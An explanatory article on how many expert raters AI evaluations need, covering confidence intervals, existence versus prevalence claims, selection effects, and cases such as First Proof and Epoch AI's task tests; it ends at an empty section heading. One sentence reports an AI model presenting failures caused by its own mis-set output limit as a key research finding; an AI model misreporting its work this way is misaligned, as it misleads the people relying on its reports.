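# Judging AI outputs with small expert panels: how many raters are needed and what a pilot can establish

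## What an expert panel measures and why panels are small

In AI evaluation, an expert panel is a group of specialists whose judgements serve as the measurement. Each panel member, or rater, reads an AI system's outputs, such as answers, proofs or reports, and gives a verdict on them. Researchers then combine the verdicts into a figure, such as an average score or the share of outputs that meet a professional standard. Many claims about what AI systems can do are based on such figures, and most of the panels behind them are small. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) covers 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long AI-written texts. Among the papers that gave the number of judges, the median was three. Not all of these judges were specialists, and almost a quarter of the 284 papers gave no number.

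### Why researchers ask experts

If a question has one right answer, a program can check the AI's answer against a key and no panel is needed, but much professional work has no key. Two sound treatment plans can differ in almost every sentence, and a plan that follows the guideline can still be wrong for the patient. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people judged AI answers on medical matters. They give much the same reason for using human judges, which is that comparison with set answers does not fully capture whether advice suits its context or is useful in practice.

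An expert panel gives researchers the opinions of some specialists who have read the AI's outputs. These opinions are often the best evidence available, but they don't directly measure the outcome of interest, which in medicine would be what happened to patients who took the advice.

Specialists are also scarce and expensive. In *Metric Match* (2026), Unell, Boneh and colleagues put the price of an oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), a study of AI replies to counselling prompts, lists a total of $10,528 for 40 hours of calibration among experts, 15 hours of reviewer training and 163 hours of main scoring. Access to the commercial AI models cost $500. For *LMR-BENCH* (2025), a test of whether AI agents can reproduce published language-modelling research, three specialists checked each of 40 papers, and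 one paper took about five hours. If every rater judges every output (a crossed design), scoring costs twice as much with six raters as with three.

### How a panel study runs

*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the usual steps in using an expert panel. In May 2026, the team at Amazon Web Services presented EvalAgent, an AI assistant that writes tests to show whether AI agents work. Agents are systems that carry out tasks over many steps, with tools such as web search. Because no answer key exists for a good test, the team had three experts compare EvalAgent's work with that of a coding assistant that lacked EvalAgent's built-in instructions. The experts compared 40 pairs, from 20 agents with two versions of the user's request for each.

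The three experts had at least three years' experience in AI engineering, knew how to build agents, and had played no part in making EvalAgent. Other teams set formal entry rules. *LMR-BENCH* required its specialists to meet two of three conditions: a doctorate or several peer-reviewed papers, two first-author papers at leading venues within five years, or service as a reviewer for such a venue (a comparable research record also counted). The pool can still be narrow, as in *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models*, where all three specialists came from one hospital.

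The rubric, or written rules for judging, used by Zhou and colleagues has five dimensions: how well the work meets the user's request (15% of the overall result), how relevant its metrics are (30%), the quality of the code (25%), the quality of the plan (15%), and how closely the code follows the plan (15%). If two plans are equally complete, the one with at least 50 fewer lines wins on plan quality, and shorter code in fewer files has an advantage on code quality. On the general version of the request, EvalAgent's plans averaged 134 lines and its rival's 584, while its code averaged 289 lines and its rival's 1,902. Part of the experts' preference therefore came from a view about brevity that the researchers had written into the rubric beforehand. That view may well be sensible, since somebody has to maintain the code, but a panel with a different rubric could still have reached a different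 verdict.

The experts then had two hours of training, with five practice comparisons and a calibration round. Calibration usually means that raters judge the same trial items and resolve differences in how they read the rubric. Nobody can tell from the published record how common this is. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used an AI model to extract the details of 2,667 tasks in which people labelled or judged text, and found some mention of training for only 18.7% of them. They also found that researchers document evaluations of AI models less fully than dataset building.

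Blinding means hiding from the raters who or what produced the work. Zhou and colleagues withheld the names of the two systems and assigned the labels A and B at random. Of the 24 studies reviewed in *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes*, six had full blinding, four had partial blinding, and 14 had none or did not report any. Blinding can also fail unnoticed if a rater recognises the style of a particular AI system.

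For each case, each expert studied the agent, read plan and code A, then plan and code B, and chose a winner or declared a tie on each dimension, with a short justification. A case took 68 minutes on average. Forty cases come to about 45 hours per expert, or 136 hours for the panel, which partly explains why the panel had three members.

Zhou and colleagues used pairwise comparisons instead of scores because people tend to be more reliable at choosing the better of two things than at rating one on a scale. But a comparison doesn't show whether either one is good. The experts preferred EvalAgent in 79.5% of comparisons, with 10.5% ties, yet about a third of the tests it wrote crashed or gave meaningless results on the first run. Of the papers that Mei and colleagues read, 26% used yes-or-no judgements, 22% pairwise comparisons, 22% a graded questionnaire-style scale and 21% some other numeric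 scale. In health care, the five-point scale is the most common.

Last, the researchers combine the verdicts. Zhou and colleagues took the majority vote, which they needed for the 8 of 40 cases where the experts disagreed on the overall winner. Others average the scores or have the raters talk until they agree. A majority vote loses information because it counts a 2–1 split the same as a unanimous verdict. Only about 30% of the papers in the review by Mei and colleagues explained how they dealt with disagreement.

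### Where "three to five" comes from

Cost explains why panels are small but not why so many have three to five members. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) traces the custom of collecting three to five labels per item to a 2008 paper from the literature on machine learning, not the literature on evaluating it. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) still describes the custom as common practice. According to *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), most researchers settle for one to five raters per item.

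In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested whether cheap lay workers could replace experts in labelling text. They hired people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid jobs, to do five tasks for which expert labels already existed. The workers decided, for example, which of two events in a text happened first, or which sense of the word "president" a passage used. Each item received ten lay labels.

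The number that later readers remembered, four lay workers to match one expert, seems to come from just one of the tasks. Workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were, and all 7,000 ratings cost two dollars. Snow and colleagues averaged the ratings of two, three, four or more workers and checked how closely the average tracked the experts' ratings. Four was the average number needed to do as well as a single expert, but two were enough for anger, surprise took nine, and even ten were too few for fear.

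Four is the number of lay workers needed to match one expert on a task where expert labels were available for checking. It can't be used to work out how many experts a researcher needs to measure the quality of AI outputs that have no answer key, and Snow and colleagues did not claim that it could.

The 2008 paper probably doesn't fully explain why panels are small, either. Of the 71 health-care studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, 47 had panels of five or fewer, 21 had six or more, and three were unclear. Most clinicians seem unlikely to have taken their panel size from a paper on labelling headlines. The expense of specialists and the convenience of an odd number when a vote has to produce a winner may have mattered as much.

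### Three specialists and fifty questions

In a hypothetical study, researchers collect 50 questions of the kind that clients ask a certain profession. An AI system and a human professional each answer all 50. Three specialists, who don't know who wrote which answer, score all 100 answers from 1 to 5 and mark whether each meets professional standard, producing 300 scores and 300 yes-or-no marks. The AI's answers score 0.3 points higher on average than the professional's, and 40 of the AI's 50 answers meet professional standard according to at least two of the three specialists.

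Real studies come close to this. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* used 50 clinical questions about oral cavity cancer, three reviewers and a five-point scale. Six AI models each answered every question three times, which gave 900 answers and 2,700 ratings.

A sample is the set of cases that researchers examine, and a population is the larger set they want to draw conclusions about. In the invented study, the 50 questions and their answers are a sample from everything that clients might ask and the AI might reply, and the three specialists are a sample from all the specialists who could have sat on the panel. A different 50 questions or a different three specialists would have given a figure other than 0.3. Suppose the first specialist favours the AI by 0.7 points on average, the second favours it by 0.3, and the third favours the human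 by 0.1. If the third were replaced by a colleague who also favours the AI by 0.7 points, the AI's lead would rise from 0.3 to 0.57 points, even though its answers were the same.

Every panel study samples both raters and cases in this way, and a large number of ratings can hide how small one of the samples is. The 2,700 ratings on oral cancer came from three people. By contrast, *CDTD-Agent*, a study of AI advice on diabetes care, had 30 senior clinicians rate recommendations for a single patient case. Its data can show how much clinicians differ over that case, but not how the system would do with other patients.

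To estimate how far off the 0.3 might be, we can first consider the questions while keeping the panel fixed. For each question, we subtract the average of the professional's three scores from the average of the AI's, which gives 50 differences with a mean of 0.3. The standard deviation measures how widely these differences spread around their mean. If it is 1.0 point and the differences follow a bell curve, the AI does worse than the professional on about 19 of the 50 questions despite its higher average.

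The standard error describes how much the mean would vary from one set of 50 questions to another. For a random sample, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, which here is 1.0/√50, or about 0.14 points. Halving it would therefore take four times as many questions.

A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors to either side of the mean, so here it runs from 0.02 to 0.58 points. If the study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true population value.

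The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no difference in the population. In the example it is about 0.04, which means that if the AI and the professional were equally good across all such questions, about 4 in every 100 sets of 50 questions would still show a gap of 0.3 or more in either direction. It does not mean there is a 4% chance that the two are equally good, though people often read it that way. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

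Statistical power is the probability that a study will reach significance if a difference of a given size exists. If the AI's true lead were 0.3 points, a study with these 50 questions would detect it only about 55% of the time, and raising that to 80% would take about 90 questions. Researchers can work this out before collecting data if they have a guess at the standard deviation. None of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues read used a power calculation to set its sample size.

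All of these figures treat the three specialists as fixed raters, meaning the only ones of interest. To support a claim about specialists in general, an analysis has to treat them as random raters, meaning a sample from a larger group whose ratings vary. Pandita and colleagues warned in 2026 that analysts can overestimate their statistical power if they ignore that the same people rate many items. In the example, the interval from 0.02 to 0.58 does not account for the difference between a specialist who favours the AI by 0.7 points and one who favours the human.

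## Existence proofs and prevalence estimates

Researchers could use the invented study of 50 questions to make at least four claims about the AI: that it has met the professional standard at least once, that it meets the standard on a given share of questions, that a given share of specialists would agree, or that it does better on average than a human professional. Three specialists may be enough for one of these claims but far too few for another.

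### Four claims and the evidence for them

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | At least one of the AI's answers meets professional standard. | One answer, a sound verdict on it, and a record of how it came about |
| Output prevalence | The AI meets the standard on 60% of questions like these. | Verdicts on the answers to a representative sample of questions |
| Expert prevalence | 80% of specialists would pass this answer. | Verdicts from a representative sample of specialists |
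| Average comparison | The AI's answers are better on average than those of human professionals. | Blind scores for AI and human answers to the same questions, with a sample of professionals as well as of questions and raters |

An existence proof is evidence that at least one output of a stated kind has occurred. It gives almost no information about prevalence, or how often such outputs occur. An AI that has given one sound answer may give another in half of its attempts, or in only one of every ten thousand.

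Expert prevalence is the share of experts who hold a given view. Suppose two of the three specialists pass an answer and the third rejects it. The third may hold an unusual view or one shared by half the profession, and three verdicts are too few to tell which. Even a unanimous panel of three leaves the share very uncertain. Statisticians can show this with conjunction analysis, a way of generalising from a few individuals who all show the same effect.

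OpenAI built its GDPval test to compare AI work with human work. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, expert graders saw work by AI models and by people without knowing which was which, and rated one as better than, as good as or worse than the other. Such a comparison doesn't show whether either side's work is good. In the invented study, the AI could lead by 0.3 points even if both sets of answers fell short of professional standard, and it could trail the professional even if it met that standard every time. The study also has only one professional. A stronger one might have erased the AI's lead, so a claim about professionals in general needs a sample of them too.

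### The existence argument

Neuroscientists face a similar problem because many of their experiments use only one or two monkeys. In *What to do if N is two?*, Fries and Maris (2021) quote a saying from their field: "One monkey is an anecdote, two monkeys are perpetual truth." They think the second monkey adds much less than their colleagues suppose, because one animal is enough to show that an effect exists and two are too few to show how common it is among monkeys. They illustrate this by asking how many talking dogs an editor should require before publishing a report of talking dogs.

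One talking dog is enough to refute the belief that no dog can talk. A second would mainly be evidence about how many dogs talk, which Fries and Maris treat as a separate question.

The editor would still have some checking to do. The sound might have come from somewhere else, it might have been a growl that happened to resemble a word, or there might have been a ventriloquist in the room. An argument from one AI output to what the AI can do has corresponding premises:

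1. The system produced this output.
2. The output has the property in question, such as being a correct proof or meeting professional standard.
3. Nobody supplied that property from outside.

If all of these hold, the system can produce an output with that property, at least under the test conditions. Panel size matters only for judging whether the output has the property. A hundred raters could agree that an answer is excellent without learning who wrote it or how much help the AI had.

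### Testing the premises on First Proof

First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics, shows how much work it can take to establish the premises. On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten lemmas, minor theorems used as steps towards larger ones. They had proved the lemmas themselves but not released the proofs. Anyone, including AI companies, had about a week to try to prove them, and the rules forbade human mathematical input, as Howlett (2026) reported in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*.

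OpenAI posted attempts at all ten First Proof problems on 14 February. Based on expert feedback, it believed that six of the attempts had a high chance of being correct. Less than a week later, it had lowered that number to five. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI accepted that its proof for problem 2 was wrong, after reading the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

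AI almost certainly wrote these proofs, but it is less clear which system did. OpenAI was still training the model and used successive versions of it. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, recalled that the model solved problems 9 and 10 early on and at least three more as training continued. Staff also ran exchanges between this model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. The proofs therefore came from several versions of an unreleased model, with some help from ChatGPT, and outsiders couldn't rerun that system to check.

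Even specialists found it hard to check whether the proofs were correct, which Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, called one of the main lessons of the round. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, AI models would cite a known result as though it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. The article credits OpenAI with five apparently correct proofs and Google DeepMind's system Aletheia with six, though experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's.

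Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *RMA*, later had ten mathematicians regrade the attempts without knowing which system had produced them. At least three mathematicians judged each problem, and a proof counted as correct or incorrect only if they all agreed. By that rule, OpenAI had three correct proofs, three incorrect ones and four without a unanimous verdict. The grading was blind, but Zhao and colleagues had an interest in the outcome because they were presenting a competing system of their own, which their panel credited with eight correct proofs.

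The exact number of correct proofs thus depends on who counts them and by what rule. The claim that at least one proof is correct is much more secure. If each of the five proofs that OpenAI still believed to be correct had an even chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance that all five were wrong would be only about 3%.

The premise about outside help seems the weakest here, and OpenAI disclosed why. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts, asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts had commented, and picked the best of a few attempts for some problems. Asking the model to spell out a step that is already right adds little, but a hint that one approach is worth another try could be most of what the model needs to find a proof. Lauren Williams, another of the organisers, asked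 how anyone could judge how much of a proof is human once people are involved.

An AI can also get help from what it reads. The organisers learned that a proof nearly identical to the one for problem 9 already existed, and that an archived website had a sketch of a proof for problem 1, though the AI models they tested still couldn't fill in its gaps. To guard against this, Zhao and colleagues had a person check every web page before their system could use it and reject any that contained or pointed to a solution. The training data for the model they used on this batch ended in August 2025, about half a year before the problems came out.

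Researchers can often narrow an existence claim until the evidence supports it. OpenAI's evidence strongly supports the claim that its model, with some human steering and selection, produced at least one correct proof of a research-level lemma. To show that the model did so unaided, OpenAI would need a complete record of what its staff told it.

### Selection among many outputs

When AI researchers generate many outputs, show them to fallible raters and report the best, they have weak evidence of what the model can do, because the raters may have scored that output highly by mistake. Similarly, recording ten thousand dogs and choosing the bark that sounds most like "hello" would be weak evidence that a dog can talk.

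Suppose that all 50 of the AI's answers in the invented study are substandard, and that each of the three specialists wrongly passes 10% of substandard answers, independently of the other two. The chance that all three pass a particular answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If the researchers had named that answer in advance, three passes would be strong evidence that it is good. But if they search all 50 answers for one with three passes, the probability that they find at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%.

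This figure rises quickly with the error rate. If each specialist wrongly passes 20% of substandard answers, all three pass a given one with probability 0.008, and the chance of at least one false success among the 50 is about 33%. With 500 answers, the chance would be 39% at a 10% error rate and 98% at 20%. Requiring only two passes out of three also raises the chance, to 76% for 50 answers even at the 10% error rate.

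Researchers therefore have to report the number of attempts. Otherwise, a reader who sees one answer with three passes can't tell whether it was the only answer or the best of 500, and the two cases deserve very different levels of trust. The count should include any outputs that the researchers discarded before the panel saw them. Such screening tends to keep the outputs that look most convincing, which, if wrong, are also the most likely to fool a specialist. With the phrase "the best of a few attempts", OpenAI discloses more than many developers do, but it doesn't give a number that a reader could use in the calculation.

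The risk is small in the invented study because at least two specialists passed 40 of the AI's 50 answers. If all 50 were substandard, a 10% error rate would produce only one or two such passes on average, and a 20% rate about five. The risk is greatest when a claim rests on one or two successes out of many attempts.

Researchers can remedy this with little extra work by having three new specialists check the chosen answer. The new panel tests a single answer named in advance, so at the 10% error rate, the chance that all three wrongly pass it is back to 1 in 1,000. This works only to the extent that the specialists' errors are independent, because a mistake that most specialists would overlook is likely to get past the new panel too.

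Selecting only the successes doesn't weaken an existence claim if verification is practically certain. In the formal language Lean, for example, a program checks every step of a proof. Zhao and colleagues' system produced proofs that Lean accepted for 213 of 300 sampled statements. A proof that Lean accepts is just as valid if a thousand attempts failed before it, although those failures matter for estimating how often the system succeeds or how much a success costs.

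### Estimating output prevalence

To estimate how often the AI meets the standard, researchers need verdicts on every answer in the sample, including the failures. Suppose all three specialists passed 30 of the 50 answers, or 60%. The Wilson interval is one good way to express the uncertainty that comes from sampling the questions.

The method tries every possible value of the true share, p, and keeps those compatible with the result. For a given p, the standard error of the share in a sample of 50 is √(p(1 − p)/50). The 95% interval contains every p within 1.96 of these standard errors of the observed 0.60. If p were 0.46, for example, the standard error would be about 0.07, and the observed share would be almost exactly 1.96 standard errors above p. The lower end of the interval is therefore 46%, and the same reasoning puts the upper end at 72%.

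A simpler textbook formula calculates the standard error from the observed share. It gives intervals similar to Wilson's when the share is in the middle of the range, but it fails near 0% and 100%. If all 50 answers passed, its interval would have zero width, implying that the AI never fails, while the Wilson interval would run from 93% to 100%.

The interval from 46% to 72% holds fixed the three specialists and the rule for combining their verdicts. The choice of specialists and the choice of rule can each matter more than the sampling of questions. If two passes out of three are enough, the AI passes on 40 of the same answers instead of 30, and the interval becomes 67% to 89%.

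Neither rule is right for every claim. Unanimity suits an existence claim, where the worry is a false success, but it can badly bias a prevalence estimate. Suppose that 60% of the AI's answers are truly up to standard and that each specialist misjudges 10% of answers in either direction, again independently. A unanimity rule would pass only about 44% of the answers, because a single mistaken rejection fails a good answer. A majority rule would pass about 59%, very close to the true 60%. The Wilson interval does not reflect the bias from unanimity.

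The interval also applies only to questions sampled like these. If the researchers took their 50 from a list of common enquiries, the result holds for common enquiries and may be far too generous for unusual ones. Similarly, the First Proof organisers took their ten lemmas from their own unreleased papers rather than at random from mathematics. OpenAI and Google DeepMind together appear to have solved as many as eight of the ten, at least partially, but this doesn't show that AI could then prove 80% of lemmas in general.

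Researchers also have to decide what counts as an attempt. The system described in *ProofCouncil* (2026) solved 6 of 10 problems in First Proof's second batch, according to referees. Its makers excluded one of the other four from further analysis because repeated technical errors had prevented any submission. The success rate is 60% with that problem and 67% without it. The lower rate is more relevant to a customer, who gets no proof whether the failure is technical or mathematical, while the higher rate is more relevant to someone studying the system's mathematical ability.

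### What failures and zeros show

One verified failure shows that the AI can fail, as long as a faulty tool or a garbled question didn't cause it. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence that the AI can't fail. If the AI gives dangerous advice on 2% of questions, a 50-question test will still produce no dangerous answers about 36% of the time.

As a rule of thumb, if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Fifty answers without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 such answers, and no finite number would lower it to zero. So a small panel study can show that an AI sometimes makes a certain mistake, but not that it never does.

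The same arithmetic applies to a test with no successes, but there another way of running the AI might have worked. Before they posted the First Proof lemmas, the organisers tried the best public models on them and got only two correct proofs. Within days, company systems had solved several of the rest. Zhao and colleagues' panel found no correct proofs among ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 working alone, but found eight when the same model ran inside their own system, which records unfinished steps and sends the model back to repair them. The zero was a fair result for the model working alone, but a very poor guide to what people could get out of it with a different set-up.

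This affects how to interpret a prominent result from November 2026. The research group Epoch AI gave six AI models real tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it sets for its employees. As Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, no model met that standard on any task.

Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain the scoring in *We tried to automate Epoch*, in their account of an earlier round in October. The score is the share of rubric items that the work satisfies, and only 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. With such a strict threshold, a model can easily have a high average and never pass. If a rubric had 20 items and a model satisfied each independently with a probability of 82%, it would satisfy all 20 only about 2% of the time.

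The threshold is reasonable for Epoch's purpose because somebody has to find and fix whatever is missing. In October, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A report with that mistake could satisfy most of a rubric and still be unusable.

However, there were only 11 tasks in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. An AI that could do a fifth of all Epoch's tasks to the required standard would still fail all 11 randomly chosen tasks about 9% of the time. Testing six models on the same tasks helps less than it may seem to, because if one model fails a task, the others are likely to fail it too.

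The tasks were also selected rather than randomly sampled. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that AI has mastered is sensible for a test meant to track what AI can't yet do, but it means that a score of zero on the remaining tasks partly reflects the selection, much as a success does when researchers pick the best of many attempts.

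The zero does support the claim that none of these six models, run as Epoch ran them, could take over any of the tasks still in the set without human correction. Epoch is well placed to judge its own work. The finding does not extend to all of that work, since Epoch itself provides a counterexample in the chart-making task. The result also depends on whose standard applies. On the data centre analysis task, Hong found that two Claude models reached the level of a contractor, but not that of an employee.

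## From three experts to experts in general

In the invented study, the 95% interval for the AI's lead, from 0.02 to 0.58 points, applies only to the three specialists who gave the scores, so it can't support a claim about what the profession thinks.

### Fixed and random raters

Sometimes researchers only need conclusions about fixed raters. Epoch AI, for example, wants AI work to meet its own standard, so it doesn't matter how another organisation would have graded it. If a hospital's three senior pharmacists will decide whether to adopt an AI system, only their opinions matter. But most published panels are used to support claims about "experts" or "clinicians" in general, and those claims require the analysis to treat raters as random.

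A large number of questions can't make up for a small number of raters. The three specialists compare the AI with the professional on 50 questions each, which gives 150 comparisons but only three people's opinions. If each specialist judged 5,000 questions, the researchers would know very precisely how strongly each of the three favors the AI or the professional, but they would learn almost nothing about a fourth specialist.

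The neuroscientists Fries and Maris use recordings from brain cells to illustrate the problem. Suppose a team records 60 cells from one monkey and 40 from another, and runs one statistical test on all 100. The result applies to a population of cells in which 60% come from the first monkey and 40% from the second. It doesn't extend to a third monkey. Similarly, pooling the 150 comparisons supports a conclusion about an imaginary profession made up entirely of copies of the three specialists.

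To generalise to the real profession, researchers can average each specialist's 50 comparisons into a single number, and then analyse the three numbers.

### The average specialist

The three numbers are 0.7, 0.3 and −0.1, where a negative number means the human led. Their mean is 0.3 and their standard deviation is 0.4. A confidence interval normally extends about two standard errors to either side of the mean. But three numbers give a very unreliable estimate of the standard deviation, so statisticians use a larger multiplier from the t distribution, which is 4.3 for three raters. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by √3, so the interval extends 2.5 standard deviations to either side. With ten raters it extends 0.72 standard deviations, and with thirty only 0.37.

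For the invented study, the interval therefore runs from −0.7 to 1.3 points. On a five-point scale, this means the average specialist could think the AI much worse than the professional or much better. The same scores produced the interval from 0.02 to 0.58, and the new one is wider only because the specialists now count as a sample. The wider interval still treats the 50 questions as fixed, and it assumes that specialists' leanings follow a bell curve, which can't be checked with three numbers.

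A panel of three can reach significance this way only if its members agree very closely. With a mean of 0.3, their standard deviation would have to be about 0.12 or less, for example if they favoured the AI by 0.18, 0.30 and 0.42 points. The requirement is stricter with two raters. Fries and Maris imagine that a brain cell's firing rate rises by 100% in one monkey. A test on two monkeys would then be significant only if the rise in the second were between 85% and 115%. A rise of 300% would make the result non-significant, because it would widen the spread more than it raised the mean.

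The sign test avoids this oddity by counting only how many specialists favour each side. If specialists were equally likely to favour either side, all three would favour the AI with probability ½ × ½ × ½, or 0.125. This is the lowest p-value three raters can produce in a one-sided test, which looks for a lead in one direction chosen beforehand, so they can't reach the conventional 0.05 however strong their preferences are. Five unanimous raters can, with a p-value of 0.03. A test that allows for a lead in either direction needs six unanimous raters. In the invented study, the third specialist favours the human, so the one-sided p-value is 0.5.

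### The share of specialists who agree

Expert prevalence, the share of specialists who would pass a particular answer, is a different quantity from the average. Suppose researchers draw three specialists at random from a large profession, and all three pass the answer. If the prevalence is p, the chance of three passes is p³. This chance is 5% when p is 0.37 and smaller when p is lower, so the one-sided 95% lower limit on p is 37%.

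A two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one, which lowers the limit to 29%. Researchers should choose between the two before they see the verdicts. Either way, a unanimous panel of three is compatible with most of the profession rejecting the answer. If two of the three pass it, the two-sided interval runs from 9% to 99%, which excludes almost no possible pass rates.

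The calculation sets the lower limit slightly too low for very small fields. If only 20 people in the world can judge a proof and a random three of them accept it, at least 9 of the 20 (45%) would accept it, at the same one-sided confidence level. The limit is higher because the three already make up 15% of the field.

Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which states how plausible each possible share was before the study, and updates it with the verdicts. With a uniform prior, which treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, three passes out of three give a 95% lower limit of 47%. The prior adds ten points to the limit here, the same effect as one more specialist passing the answer, since four passes out of four would give 47% without any prior.

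A more sceptical analyst, who started as if one specialist had already rejected the answer, would get a limit of 34% from the same three passes. With thirty passes out of thirty, the two analysts would get limits of 91% and 86%, so the choice of prior would matter much less. For a panel of three, that choice can matter as much as another rater's verdict, and researchers who use a prior need to justify it.

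### Conjunction analysis

Researchers can see directly whether a specialist gave a pass mark. But they often want to know about a tendency, such as whether a specialist generally prefers the AI's answers, and they have to infer it from scores that vary by chance. Conjunction analysis, which brain-imaging researchers introduced in the 1990s, allows for mistakes in that inference.

Researchers first test each specialist separately, looking for an effect in a direction they chose beforehand. The formula that Fries and Maris use has three ingredients. The share of the population that truly has the tendency is γ. If a specialist has it, the test detects it with probability β, and if not, the test still comes out positive with probability α. The chance of a positive test for one randomly chosen specialist is then α(1 − γ) + βγ, and the chance that all N tests are positive is

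[α(1 − γ) + βγ]ᴺ.

To find the lowest plausible share, researchers set this equal to 0.05 and solve for γ. They usually fix α at 0.05 too, but they can't measure β, because that would require knowing which specialists truly have the tendency. Fries and Maris assume that β is 1. This is the cautious choice, since a lower value would raise the result and can lead to nonsense. With β at 0.8, for example, thirty positive tests would imply a minimum share of 114%. With β at 1, the solution is

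γ = (0.05^(1/N) − 0.05) / 0.95.

For three specialists, this gives a minimum share of 34%, slightly less than the 37% for plain verdicts, because each positive test might be a false alarm. A minimum share of 50% requires five specialists, 70% requires nine, and 90% requires thirty.

| Raters, all agreeing | Minimum share, plain verdicts | Minimum share, conjunction analysis | One-sided sign test p-value | Reach of 95% t-interval, in standard deviations |
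|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 34% | 0.125 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 55% | 53% | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 74% | 73% | 0.001 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 90% | 90% | below 0.000001 | 0.37 |

The invented panel's results don't establish any of these minimum shares. If each specialist's differences have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the first specialist's lead of 0.7 for the AI is clearly significant and the second's lead of 0.3 is not. One positive test among three isn't much evidence, because three tests produce at least one false positive 14% of the time even if no specialist favours the AI. The lower limit on the share of experts who favour the AI is therefore zero.

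Fries and Maris regard 0.5 as the lowest useful share, because it means at least half the population shows the effect. They conclude that studies of two or three animals should claim nothing about animals in general. That standard seems too strict for some claims about AI. If three randomly chosen doctors all judge an answer dangerous, the plain bound implies that more than a third of doctors would probably agree, and a hospital might reasonably withdraw the system on that basis. But if a company advertises that doctors approve of its AI's answers, a minimum of a third is far too low.

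### The case for two out of three

In *The statistical power of three monkeys* (2022), Laurens defends using small samples to identify the typical result without mistaking an outlier for it. A single monkey may be an outlier because of unusual anatomy, an odd way of solving the task or a misplaced electrode. Laurens limits the argument to yes-or-no findings and other differences in kind, and agrees that measuring an average takes a larger sample.

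Suppose 90% of specialists would give the same verdict on an answer and 10% the opposite. A researcher who asks one specialist will report the minority view 10% of the time. Asking two and requiring them to agree cuts this error to 1%, but 18% of the time the two disagree and the researcher has no result. Requiring three to agree cuts the error to 0.1% and leaves no result 27% of the time.

Laurens recommends accepting the answer that at least two of three specialists give. The result is wrong only if two or all three hold the minority view, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. This rule always produces an answer to a yes-or-no question. Researchers can also save effort by asking two specialists first and bringing in the third only if they disagree, which requires an average of 2.2 specialists per question.

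The rule holds up fairly well in two harder cases that Laurens simulated. In the first, 80% of animals show the typical result and the rest show one of three different abnormal ones. The error is 4.2%, and 6.1% of studies end without a result. In the second, two results are equally typical, at 40% each. The rule finds one of them about 70% of the time and reports an abnormal result 4.3% of the time, but a study that finds one typical result gives no sign that there is another.

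Laurens does not dispute the arithmetic of conjunction analysis and gets nearly the same limits from the N-out-of-M approach, but disagrees with Fries and Maris about how useful those limits are. A positive result in one animal supports only the claim that at least 5% of animals would show the effect, and positive results in two raise that minimum to 22%. Fries and Maris consider the gain too small to matter. Laurens considers it real progress because it rules out most flukes, meaning results that would appear in fewer than about a fifth of animals.

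The weakness of the two-of-three rule is that its 2.8% error rate depends on the assumption that 90% of specialists agree, which a panel of three can't confirm. If only 70% share the majority view, the panel still gives a clear answer, but it reports the minority view 22% of the time. If 60% share it, that rises to 35%.

Even if the 90% is right, the 2.8% is an average over unanimous and split panels. Unanimous panels are almost never wrong, but when a panel splits 2–1, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. That is the same error rate as a single specialist's, because two opposing votes cancel out and leave one. So in the invented study, the 10 answers that only two specialists passed have much weaker support than the 30 that all three passed.

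Researchers can partly check the assumption if their panel judges many items. At 90% agreement, a panel of three should split on about 27% of them. The experts who compared EvalAgent with its rival disagreed on the overall winner in 8 of 40 cases, or 20%, which fits the assumption well. However, those experts had trained together, so colleagues without that training might have disagreed more. The mathematicians who regraded OpenAI's First Proof attempts were not unanimous on 4 of 10, even though the standard for judging a proof is much more settled than the standards for most professional work.

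The two-of-three rule therefore seems reasonable for questions the field is known to agree on, where the main risk is that one rater misread the answer. It is much less suitable for finding out whether the field agrees.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

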